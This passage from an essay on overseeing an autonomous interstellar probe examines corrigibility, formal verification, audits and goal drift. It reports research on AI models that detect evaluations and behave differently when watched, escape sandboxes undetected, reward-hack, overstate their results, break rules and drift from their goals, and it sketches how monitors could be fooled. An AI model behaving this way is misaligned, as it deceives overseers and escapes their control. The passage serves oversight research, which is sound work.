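The best argument for following an order as worded is that nobody can check a claim about what people would have wanted. "They would have agreed" can justify almost anything, especially when the agent making the claim is also the only witness to the facts. The risk also grows with repetition. Suppose a probe departs from its orders several times, and each departure has a 95% chance of being acceptable to its principal. If the chances are independent, the probability that all of them are acceptable is about 60% after ten departures and 36% after twenty. The problem is worse with Carey's faulty system, which would be sincerely wrong about what people wanted. Its principal would need it to follow an explicit order precisely when it was most confident that the order was a mistake.

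The phrase "what they would want now" is also ambiguous. It may mean what the people who gave the order would want if they learned one new fact, such as the state of the motor, or what people on Earth have come to value since then. A probe has good evidence about the motor, but its knowledge of public opinion is at least 4.3 years old and comes through a narrow link. It would be reasonable to let the probe correct for new facts, but not guess at new values.

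Even then, the agent's freedom to interpret its instructions should depend on whether the principal could reverse the result. If the probe stops taking daily photographs and reports why, the principal can order it to resume, and only some pictures are lost. If the probe lands because it is sure its principal would have approved, no later order can undo the landing. The more persuasive the agent finds the case for an irreversible exception, the less weight that should carry, because a system with mistaken aims would also find its own arguments persuasive.

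### Corrigibility as the only aim

Most proposals try to add corrigibility to a system that also has a task to pursue. Harms thinks this combination is the problem, because any other goal can give the system a reason to resist correction. In *0. CAST*, he argues that training for corrigibility as one of many desirable properties is probably a bad idea. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building AI models whose single overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Such a system would protect itself only because people can't use or correct a machine that has broken down.

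This would change how a probe handled the lander. The probe would ask its principal rather than compare 4 with 3.2 and act, because it would not weigh the value lost by waiting. Asking would leave the principal worse off by 0.8 on average, but the probe would not stop asking merely because it had become overconfident.

It is less clear what such a system should do when it can't reach anyone. The probe can't shorten the 8.6-year delay, so it can help people to correct it mainly by keeping full records, saving fuel and putting off anything permanent. Harms's illustrations suggest that when a decision can't wait, the agent should choose the option with the least lasting effect and report it as soon as possible. For example, a probe would repair a failing battery, but it would probably not visit a passing comet unless its mandate already authorised such visits. The principal would therefore have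 to give permission in advance for almost everything adventurous that it wanted done.

Harms also says that if the principal dies, or is missing for a long time without explanation, the agent should finish its current order in a straightforward way and then make itself dormant, unless the principal has named a successor. On Earth, a few weeks of silence might count as missing. A probe at Alpha Centauri would need a much longer limit and would have to leave its receiver on in case someone called. A broken transmitter on Earth could end the mission if the limit were too short, but with no limit the probe might go on working for an institution that no longer existed.

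This degree of obedience is dangerous if the wrong people give the orders. A purely corrigible agent has no values of its own that would lead it to refuse a terrible order. It might warn its principal and ask for confirmation, but it would then comply. Anyone who took over the transmitter and its keys would therefore control the probe.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a compromise that keeps the task but ranks it last. The system has five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its impact and, finally, doing its job. No gain on the job can outweigh a loss on the objectives above it. The paper proves that the chance of breaking a safety rule stays within a limit over many rounds, even if the system has learned each objective imperfectly. A ranking like this would presumably also lead a probe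 to wait for an answer even when the delay harmed its work. But the ranking can't make a late answer useful, and the probe would still need to know what to do when no answer could come in time.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms noted that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal, with no benchmarks or training runs. He has also withdrawn his mathematical definition of corrigibility, after finding that an agent that maximised it could have an incentive to make the world as bad as possible. Nobody had noticed this flaw when he first published the definition. He had hoped that a nearly corrigible system would help people find and fix its remaining faults, but he now expects that process to break down much sooner than he once did. If a probe at Alpha Centauri developed a fault, people would need at least 12.9 years to learn of it, send a correction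 and find out whether it had worked.

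## Verification before departure and after the fact

Engineers would much rather find a fault before departure than learn of it 4.3 years after it has done its damage. How well they can do that depends on what they are checking. Suppose the *specification*, the written statement of what the software must do, limits a probe to using 5% of its fuel on unplanned visits in any 8.6-year period. People can ask whether the software obeys this rule, whether the rule is a good one, and whether the probe chose well when it used 2% of its fuel to visit one comet.

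| Question | Before departure | After the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software meet its specification? | Largely, through tests and proofs | Records may expose faults that escaped |
| Is the specification right? | Partly, through review and simulation | Events at the destination may show what it left out |
| Did the system decide well? | No, though tests show how it tends to decide | Yes, if enough evidence of what it knew reaches Earth |

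These answers are largely independent. A probe could stay within the limit for decades and still waste all the fuel it was allowed to use.

### A fault that 300 hours of testing missed

Even the software can be hard to verify, as was the case with Remote Agent, the planning software that NASA tested on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. Engineers usually test a program by running it on chosen cases. In *model checking*, they write a simplified model of the program, and a computer checks every state the model can reach. If any sequence of steps breaks a stated requirement, the tool prints that sequence.

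*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center tried this method two years before the flight. The group modeled part of the component that carried out Remote Agent's plans, reducing about 3,000 lines of code to 500. Building the model took 12 person-weeks, but each check then took at most 20 seconds. The checks exposed five errors, which the developers agreed that testing would probably have missed.

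One error was in a small monitoring task that slept until something changed on the spacecraft. The task checked for new events before going to sleep, but if one arrived between the check and the sleep, the task missed it and stayed asleep. The group suggested making the check and the sleep a single uninterruptible step.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but then it failed to carry out a command. Two of its tasks had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The 1997 model check had found the same pattern of error in a different part of the program. Programmers wrote the part that failed after that check ended, and nobody model-checked it.

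More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had never triggered the fault. It depended on the order in which the steps of the two tasks ran, which the testers couldn't control. Two tasks of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders.

A long run of clean tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the flight had matched the tests exactly, 300 hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur less than about once per 100 hours on average. To show with the same confidence that they occur less than once per 40-year voyage, engineers would need about 120 years of clean testing. They could run 120 copies for a year instead, but that wouldn't reveal faults that appear only after decades of continuous running.

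The recovery went well because Earth was close. People used low-level commands to collect data from the spacecraft, found the cause the same afternoon, and ran a six-hour scenario that Friday that met the remaining objectives. They also wrote a patch but didn't send it, because they hadn't tested it enough and thought the fault was very unlikely to recur. The same exchange with Alpha Centauri would take 17.2 years, because the news, the request for data, the data and the new scenario would each take 4.3 years to travel.

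That weekend, the Ames group tested whether model checking could have found the fault. They received the source code without being told where the error was, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and by Sunday had a model that reproduced the deadlock. But some of them recognised the pattern from 1997, so the exercise doesn't show how quickly the method would find an unfamiliar fault.

Verification covers only the code that engineers checked, so any later change has to be verified again. A probe that revises its own methods might write much of its software after departure, so it would need to carry the tools to verify that software.

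### Machine-checked proof in 2026

Model checking can miss an error that the simplified model leaves out. A formal proof can cover the code itself, for every input within the proof's scope, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code.

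AI has changed how much work formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. For one library that runs on RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the project at a billion lines of proof code.

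Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that nobody has to trust an AI that writes proofs, because although it may produce nonsense, the checker will reject an invalid proof and make it try again. This could help a probe that revises its own software. Engineers could install a proof checker that the probe cannot alter, and the probe could then run new software only with a valid proof that the software preserves the power reserve and stays within the fuel limit. The check would run on the probe, so the communication delay would not affect it.

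However, a valid proof may establish something other than what people wanted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes one way this happens, which is that the formal description may not match the real program. When researchers asked Claude to describe one widely used piece of software, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

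The statement may also be true for a useless reason. Tolmach and Klaus describe a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). An AI system that translated the claim into formal language declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. A mandate could fail in the same way. "The probe never lands on a world where it has detected life" is easy to prove if the probe's software never records a detection.

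Trained models are harder to verify. Engineers can prove that a computer multiplies a network's weights correctly and never runs out of memory. But they can't prove that the network recognises "a world that may have life", because nobody has a formal definition of one. The network can therefore mistake frost for dust even when its software runs without errors.

Engineers can get more from proof by applying it to the software around the network. A short program could block any engine command from the network that would take the probe below a set altitude. The proof would hold however bad the network's decisions were. It would still depend on assumptions about the physical machine, such as that the altitude reading is accurate and that no command can reach the engines by another route.

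### Why safety needs a time limit

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no method can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

The result is based on the halting problem. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that runs it in the background and behaves perfectly unless the program finishes, in which case the agent disables its own off switch. A method that could always predict whether such an agent would misbehave could also predict whether any given program would finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

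Nayebi's theorem concerns an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has rewritten, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. Engineers could work out everything that Pioneer 4's timer would ever do, for example. The theorem leaves principals with three options: use only agents simple enough to analyse, accept a probability instead of a guarantee, or detect violations and respond to them. At Alpha Centauri, a response from Earth would arrive at least 8.6 years after a violation, so the principal would have to rely more on simple agents and estimates of risk.

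The problem becomes manageable with a time limit. Nayebi shows that a randomized algorithm can efficiently certify an agent for a fixed number of steps. The developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which keeps the model's weights secret, to convince an outsider that the check succeeded.

A time limit on certification fits well with a mandate that expires. The principal could certify the agent only until the mandate lapses and require a new check before renewing it. But the limit can't be very short. An agent that makes one decision a minute would make about 4.5 million during a single 8.6-year round trip.

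The more serious limitation is that the check needs a full description of the environment as well as the agent. Nobody can supply one for a planet that no spacecraft has visited, so the certificate would apply to a simulated planet. If engineers ran the check by sampling simulated histories, they could show only that violations are rare, not that they never occur. After 3,000 clean runs, for example, they could be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about one in 1,000. Nayebi adds that the work isn't a ready-made solution for today's language models.

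### Systems that suspect a test

Findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, suggest that a system may not behave in the field as it does in laboratory tests of judgement. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

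The 96% figure makes a good test result weaker evidence, but it isn't a rate of deception, because a model that wonders whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, and only 40 of 1,000 clean tests would be informative. The tests would then show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, rather than below about 0.3%.

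An interstellar mission would make this worse. A test on the ground has to simulate conditions at another star, and a capable system might notice flaws in the simulation. After 40 years in flight, with consistent readings of a real planet from every instrument, the system would have strong evidence that the test was over. It would also know that its principal could not intervene for years.

Engineers can reduce the difference between tests and the mission by testing with recorded spacecraft data and by giving the same system real work nearer Earth. A probe that behaved well for ten years near Neptune, where it could waste real fuel and the round-trip delay was eight hours, would provide better evidence than one tested only in simulations. However, its system could still factor in that people were able to correct it the same day.

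*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Training when results come too late

Developers often train AI systems by trial and error, rewarding actions that turn out well. That doesn't work for a decision whose consequences take decades to appear. A simulator can show consequences quickly, but a system may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

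The alternative is to score how the system works instead of what it achieves. In *process supervision*, people judge each step of the system's reasoning. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches on competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained one scoring model on human judgements of individual steps and another on whether final answers were right. Each model then chose among up to 1,860 attempted solutions per problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on answers.

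Mathematics is relatively easy to verify because a competent person can tell whether a step is valid. It is much harder to judge whether following moving patches is a better use of fuel than finishing a map.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed a method for choices whose effects come later, in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step *t* to increase

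*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* gives later rewards less weight. The system therefore learns any early move that raises later rewards, including moves its makers would consider cheating. MONA trains the same action to increase only

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ,

where *A*ₜ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the future. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but what happens afterwards never enters the score for that action.

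In one experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push a single box into a hole, and a camera would end the task once it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others to collect more reward. In another experiment, a language model had to write tests for a program and then the program itself, and ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass. The agents trained with MONA learned neither trick, because MONA does not credit an early action with the later reward it makes possible.

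This suits long delays because a panel on Earth can judge a simulated probe's plan for a comet on the day the probe proposes it. But the method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and a system trained this way may give up a good plan because the overseer can't see its merit. If overseers base their approval on how similar actions turned out, the incentive to manipulate outcomes can return. The experiments involved short tasks in which the researchers already knew what cheating would look like. For a mission to another star, the panel's approval would be only as reliable as its guesses about conditions nobody has observed.

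Scoring the reasoning also works only if the system writes its reasoning down. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a competitor about six minutes. A panel that approved every written step could therefore miss a growing share of the thinking behind a decision.

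### What evidence can cross a thin link

Once the probe has arrived, its principal can start to examine real decisions, but only through what the probe sends home. A link at Voyager 1's data rate carries about 630 megabytes a year. A camera taking one ten-megabyte picture a minute would produce more than 8,000 times as much.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
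| Log of commands | What the probe did, and when | Why it did so, and whether the log is complete |
| Raw instrument data | What the agent could have known | What was in the data it didn't send |
| Replay on an identical copy | Whether the same inputs lead to the same decision | Faults caused by timing or ageing hardware |
| Independent sensor | Whether an event really happened | The agent's reasons |
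| Cryptographic proof of origin | Which model produced a message | Whether the message is true |

Replay may be the most useful of these for judging a decision. If engineers keep an exact copy of the system on Earth, they can give it the same inputs and see whether it chooses the same comet. They can then remove one measurement and see whether the choice changes, which is better evidence of the system's reasons than its own explanation. But the copy needs everything that influenced the original, including notes and software that the probe wrote after launch. Replay can also miss a fault like Remote Agent's, which would not recur if the copy ran the same commands in a slightly different order.

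A log of actions can mislead even people who receive all of it immediately. In another AISI test, researchers told models to try to escape from a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Unlike a live monitor, an auditor on Earth would have years to study a log, but the log would probably be much less complete.

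Engineers could also check a probe's account of its engine use against the frequency of its radio signal. If the probe transmits at 8.4 gigahertz, a burn that changes its speed by one metre per second along the line to Earth shifts the frequency by 28 hertz. A system that controlled its own transmitter could hide the burn by adjusting the frequency, so a principal would want a separate sensor and transmitter that the system cannot alter.

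Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic system in which a developer commits to a particular model and can then prove that each response came from it. Such a proof could show that a report from Alpha Centauri came from the model that engineers approved, not one that replaced it on the way. It wouldn't show that the camera worked or that the model described the picture honestly.

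If the agent selects the evidence, it can send many accurate records and still leave out the one that matters, as East India Company captains left private trade out of theirs. People on Earth can request particular records instead, but they have to wait 8.6 years for them.

A principal could avoid that wait by selecting records at random. For example, the probe could use standard cryptography to compute a short digital fingerprint of its complete log each day, in a form that lets people on Earth check single records against it. Sending the fingerprint at Voyager's data rate would take less than two seconds, and nobody could alter a record afterwards without causing a detectable mismatch. Earth would broadcast a new random number every day, and the first to arrive after the probe has sent its fingerprint would determine which records it must transmit. The probe has no access to that number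 in advance, and people on Earth can confirm the order of events because they know how long the signals take.

Random sampling is good at detecting repeated misconduct but poor at detecting a single act. If 1% of the records show misconduct, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same sample has only a 0.03% chance of including a single bad record among a million. The mandate should therefore require the probe to report every engine burn, lander release and software change, with random sampling for the rest. Neither method can expose a record that was false when the probe wrote it.

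### When the agent reports on itself

An agent's own summaries are short enough to send quickly over a low-bandwidth link, but relying on them is risky because a summary can look sound and still misrepresent the original. Translating claims into formal language carries a somewhat similar risk. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into formal language. A computer accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Having a second AI check the work may not be enough. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in specifications written by language models.

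Exaggeration may be a more common problem than outright denial. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

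These studies tested translation, so they can't show how often a probe would misreport its own work, and they don't prove an intention to deceive. But the researchers found the errors only because they could compare the translations with the originals. A principal that received only summaries couldn't make that comparison.

A principal can make misleading summaries easier to catch by setting the format of the probe's reports before launch. The format should require specific claims, such as "The probe has mapped 83% of the surface at ten metres per pixel", which a few randomly chosen pictures could contradict, instead of vague ones that are hard to check, such as "The survey is largely complete". It should also require the probe to list what it tried without success, since an agent that chooses its own headings can omit failures without writing anything false.

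### A good outcome and a good decision

Suppose accurate and complete records show that a probe landed on a planet that turned out to be lifeless. The landing did no harm, but the decision to land may still have been reckless. If the instruments indicated a 5% chance of life before the landing, the probe took a risk that its principal would have refused.

One result is usually weak evidence about an agent's judgement. Suppose a careful agent's decisions turn out well 90% of the time and a reckless agent's 80% of the time, and the principal initially considers both kinds equally likely. One success raises the probability that the agent is careful from 50% to only 53%, and ten successes in a row raise it to about 76%. A single failure lowers it from 50% to 33%, so a careful agent could easily lose its principal's trust through bad luck.

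Results are even less informative when the danger is rare. If a reckless landing contaminates a living world one time in 100, the other 99 will look fine. At Alpha Centauri, a principal might see only one landing in a generation.

The same gap appears in simpler tasks. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind reported that the best earlier system made reasoning errors in 14% of the solutions that reached the right answer. Their best system reduced this to 3.4%, an improvement that grading only the answers would have missed.

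An auditor should reconstruct what the agent knew when it chose, and ask whether the choice was reasonable on that evidence and within the mandate. This requires records made before the outcome is known. A space probe, for example, could send its estimate of the risk, the alternatives it considered and its prediction of the result before it acts, so that it can't adjust them afterwards to fit what happened. With enough predictions, the principal can also check whether events that the probe rates at 5% happen about 5% of the time.

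### What a late audit can still do

The most practical use of an audit is to correct the next system. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI did this after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

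Over interstellar distances the cycle is slower, but a later probe can benefit even if it has already left. For example, the second probe might leave Earth in year 4 with the flaw that ruined the first in year 0. If engineers received the news in year 4.3 and had tested a correction by year 6, their message would reach the second probe about three months later, nearly 38 years before it arrives. The message could correct software or the mandate, but not a flawed part.

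An audit can also establish who was responsible, which depends on what went wrong. If the software broke a sound rule, the people who verified it may be at fault. If it followed a bad rule, the fault may lie with the people who wrote or approved the specification. If it stayed within its mandate and chose badly, the principal may have granted too much discretion. On a 40-year voyage, the first evidence from the destination would reach Earth more than 44 years after launch, when many of these people would have retired or died. For later auditors to distinguish bad luck from negligence, the principal would have to archive the exact model, the test results and any objections that staff raised.

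An audit after the act can at best lead to a late order that limits ongoing damage. It cannot prevent the act or restore a planet that the probe has already contaminated.

The expectation of an audit can still influence an agent beforehand. An agent that cares about a penalty *S* and would gain *g* from breaking the rules has a reason to obey if

*g* < *qδS*,

where *q* is the chance that the audit exposes it and *δ* is how much a penalty after the delay matters compared with an immediate one. If *q* is one half and the agent discounts the future by 10% a year, a penalty that arrives after 8.6 years must be about five times the gain. An immediate penalty would need to be only twice the gain. If the agent doesn't care about anything the principal can withhold, *S* is zero and the audit deters nothing.

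One of the few ways a principal could act on an audit is to renew a permission or let it expire. If permission for unplanned visits ends in year 20, an agent that values those visits has a reason to keep a clean record until year 11.4, when the last report that can affect the renewal leaves the probe. Later conduct can affect only later renewals, so the agent loses this reason to behave well in the final 8.6 years of its last permission. Deterring it then would require enforcement on the spot.

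A late audit may do more to influence the people who build the probe. A company that expects an investigation has a reason to test more carefully, though a 44-year delay weakens that reason too. At an interest rate of 3%, a fine of $100 million payable when the first evidence arrives is equivalent to about $27 million today, and the company's managers might expect to be gone by then. A government could bring the cost forward by requiring the company to buy insurance before launch, priced according to how well the company has verified the system.

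## Keeping a system's aims unchanged for decades

Engineers can test only the version of the system that leaves Earth. After 40 years of travel and another 20 at work in Alpha Centauri, a probe will have learned from its surroundings and may have repaired its computers and rewritten some of its software. Its principal needs to know whether it still has the aims it had at launch.

### Which changes count as goal drift

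*Goal drift* is gradual, unauthorised change in what a system pursues. Many changes to a probe would not count as goal drift.

| What changes | Example | Is it goal drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, through damage | Radiation flips one bit, and a fuel limit of 5% becomes 37% | No, it is a sudden fault, though it can do as much harm |
| Knowledge and habits, through learning | The probe learns where ice forms, or comes to prefer dramatic pictures to useful ones | Only if its preferences change as well as its beliefs |
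| Software, through self-repair or self-modification | The probe rewrites its image software, or its test for whether a rewrite is an improvement | Only if the change affects its goals or that test |
| Copies | A probe builds others, and each generation adds small errors to the mandate | Yes, if the errors build up |
| The meaning of an unchanged text | "A world that may have life" comes to cover fewer worlds | Yes, if its authors would reject the new reading |

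Reinterpretation is the hardest of these to detect, because the mandate's wording stays the same and comparing files would reveal nothing. Suppose the probe's mandate forbids landing on "a world that may have life". After studying barren moons for 15 years, the probe starts to treat faint traces of methane as ordinary geology. It may have learned something true about methane or relaxed the ban.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the line between acceptable adaptation and drift as an open problem, with several proposed measures but no standard one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest three warning signs of drift. The system's aims may plainly contradict its original instructions. An earlier version of the system, given a fair summary of the new reasoning, may be confident that the reasoning violates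 a rule meant to have no exceptions. Or the system's conclusion may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it received the arguments. They add that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so the earlier version should object only when it is very sure.

### Error correction and the stored original

Finnveden and his co-authors think machines could keep the same aims for far longer than a voyage to Alpha Centauri would take. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that people could use such AI to build institutions that competently pursue any of a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

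The argument begins with error correction. A computer stores a goal as digits, so it can keep several copies and restore any digit that differs from the majority. If faults are independent, the chance that random damage will corrupt most of the copies of a digit falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The same method can protect calculations if several processors perform each step and pass on the most common result. For a calculation with *w* operations, the total work then grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even for very long calculations.

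An institution on Earth could also keep copies on several continents, so no local accident would destroy them all. On a single probe, one collision could destroy every copy.

Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, it can't prevent changes that result from programs running correctly. A probe has to learn, and if its aims depend on the same network as its knowledge, anything it learns might change them.

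Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the original system and starting a fresh copy of it to interpret new cases. The copy has had no chance to drift, and it learns only what it needs for the decision. Several copies could receive the evidence in different orders and then compare their conclusions. For routine work, systems could return frequently to a state that engineers have tested. They warn that resetting AI systems in this way could seriously wrong them if the systems have interests that matter morally.

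The probe whose assessment of methane has changed could start three copies of the system that left Earth and have them judge whether the mandate allows a landing. If all three judged that it doesn't after receiving the full evidence, the older system's reading of the ban would be suspect. But the copies would have no information about the previous 55 years, and the only system on board that could brief them might be the one under suspicion, so they should receive the raw measurements as well as its summary. They would also have every flaw that the original had at launch.

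### A vote among copies

Suppose three copies vote on whether the mandate allows a landing, and each has a probability *p* of 1% of answering wrongly because of a random fault. If the faults are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies fail, which has a probability of

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.03%.

Now suppose the original system also had a flaw that makes every copy misread the mandate in 0.5% of cases.

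| Copies voting | Wrong votes with random faults only | Wrong votes with the shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% |

Adding copies soon removes almost all the random errors, but it can't bring the last column below 0.5%. When the shared flaw causes an error, the vote is also unanimous, so the wrong answer looks especially reliable. Voting can even increase the error rate. If each copy independently gets a certain kind of question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

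*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides AI errors into a systematic part, where a system favours a particular wrong answer, and an inconsistent part, where its answers vary. Voting reduces only the inconsistent part. Systems built by different teams would probably share fewer flaws, although they might have learned from much of the same human writing.

The copies also have to repair one another. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of developing a permanent fault, and that faulty copies all give the same wrong answer. Without repairs, each copy has a 33% chance of being faulty after 40 years, and a majority of three has a 26% chance of being wrong. If the copies compare themselves every year and overwrite any that differs from the other two, the chance that a faulty majority forms within 40 years is about 1.2%.

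### What experiments have found

No experiment has followed an AI agent for decades. Researchers instead run agents through many steps in a short time, often while pushing them towards a different goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models from 2024 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. They instructed each model to pursue one goal, such as reducing carbon emissions, and gave it emails and news articles that favored another, such as profit. They ran each test 20 times, and some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. All four models drifted from their goals to some degree, although the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly.

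In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. They drifted more through inaction than action, mainly by failing to sell shares they had bought for the temporary goal. Replacing the temporary phase with filler of equal length greatly reduced the drift in most cases, so length alone didn't seem to be the cause. The models seemed to repeat the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive. A probe that had spent 40 years saving power might similarly go on saving it after arrival, when it should be exploring.

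Newer models do better at the same task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that only the older GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps, while the other models they tested showed at most minor fluctuations. But when other models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. This is a problem for the plan to restore an original system, because a fresh copy that reads a drifted system's records might adopt the drift.

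Agents can also drift towards values they acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written rule and 12 tasks, and placed comments in the code that argued against the rule. Two of the three models were more likely to break a rule that conflicted with security or privacy than one that protected them. In one test the rule put speed ahead of a security check, and by the ninth task GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run. Many people would sympathise with that choice, but it went against the principal's instructions.

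Agents on long tasks summarise their history to save space, and the summary can omit a standing instruction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this with rules that included a ban on sending email outside the company. Seven models never broke the rules when they had the full text, but after a summary they broke them in 30% of cases on average. Adding the original rule back after each summary reduced this to zero. Chen used very short summaries, which made omissions more likely. A probe with decades of records would also have to summarise them, but its engineers could easily leave the mandate unsummarised.

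Ordinary learning is harder to make safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent store lessons from three rounds of normal programming work. The share of harmful code requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although nobody had changed its weights.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. The self-updating agents completed more tasks, 47% compared with 36%. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests while the unchanged agents failed none, but this overstates the risk because the researchers had searched for cases where only the self-updating agent failed. Across all the tasks tried during that search, the self-updating agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged agents 24%. One agent had written itself a tool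 that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

These results show that learning can weaken safety without an attacker. They don't show how often this happens, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds that nobody has established that.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a stronger claim, that a group of AI agents cannot keep evolving in complete isolation and remain as safe as it was at the start. They consider agents that train only on their own output. If π\* is the human standard of safety and Θₜ is the state of the system after *t* rounds, the information that the system holds about the standard obeys

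*I*(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π\*; Θₜ).

On their own, the agents can't learn more about human standards than they already know. But the formula allows the information to stay the same, as it would in a stored original that nobody alters. To argue that safety declines, Wang and colleagues need further assumptions, chiefly that rare kinds of safe behaviour drop out of the training data and then fade. A probe also wouldn't be completely isolated, since corrections could still reach it by radio.

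Experiments have found different patterns of drift over time. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually as models trained on self-generated data. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (*Drift No More?*, 2025) found that drift levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it, although they studied short conversations and mostly small models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a third pattern in a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model suddenly went off course in some runs and rarely recovered.

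### How long to trust an agent whose bias grows

The pattern matters for how long a principal should rely on an agent. The rule for stale orders tolerates a constant bias of up to σ√*L* in an agent that makes no errors of its own, where σ measures how much the right action typically changes in a year and *L* is the age in years of the order's information. As an illustration, suppose instead that bias starts at zero and grows by ρ each year. Discretion then beats stale orders only until the mission reaches an age of

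*T* = σ√*L* / ρ.

If σ is 1, *L* is 8.6 and ρ is 0.05, *T* is about 59 years. A probe that takes 40 years to reach Alpha Centauri would have about 19 years there before its principal would be better off relying on stale orders from Earth.

The result depends most on the assumption that drift is steady and always in the same direction, and other patterns of drift give very different answers. It also assumes that the probe drifts as fast during the voyage as after it, and that the people on Earth don't drift. If the probe has a bias of 1 at launch, the limit falls to 39 years, which is reached before the probe arrives.

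| How bias develops | When stale orders become better |
|---|---|
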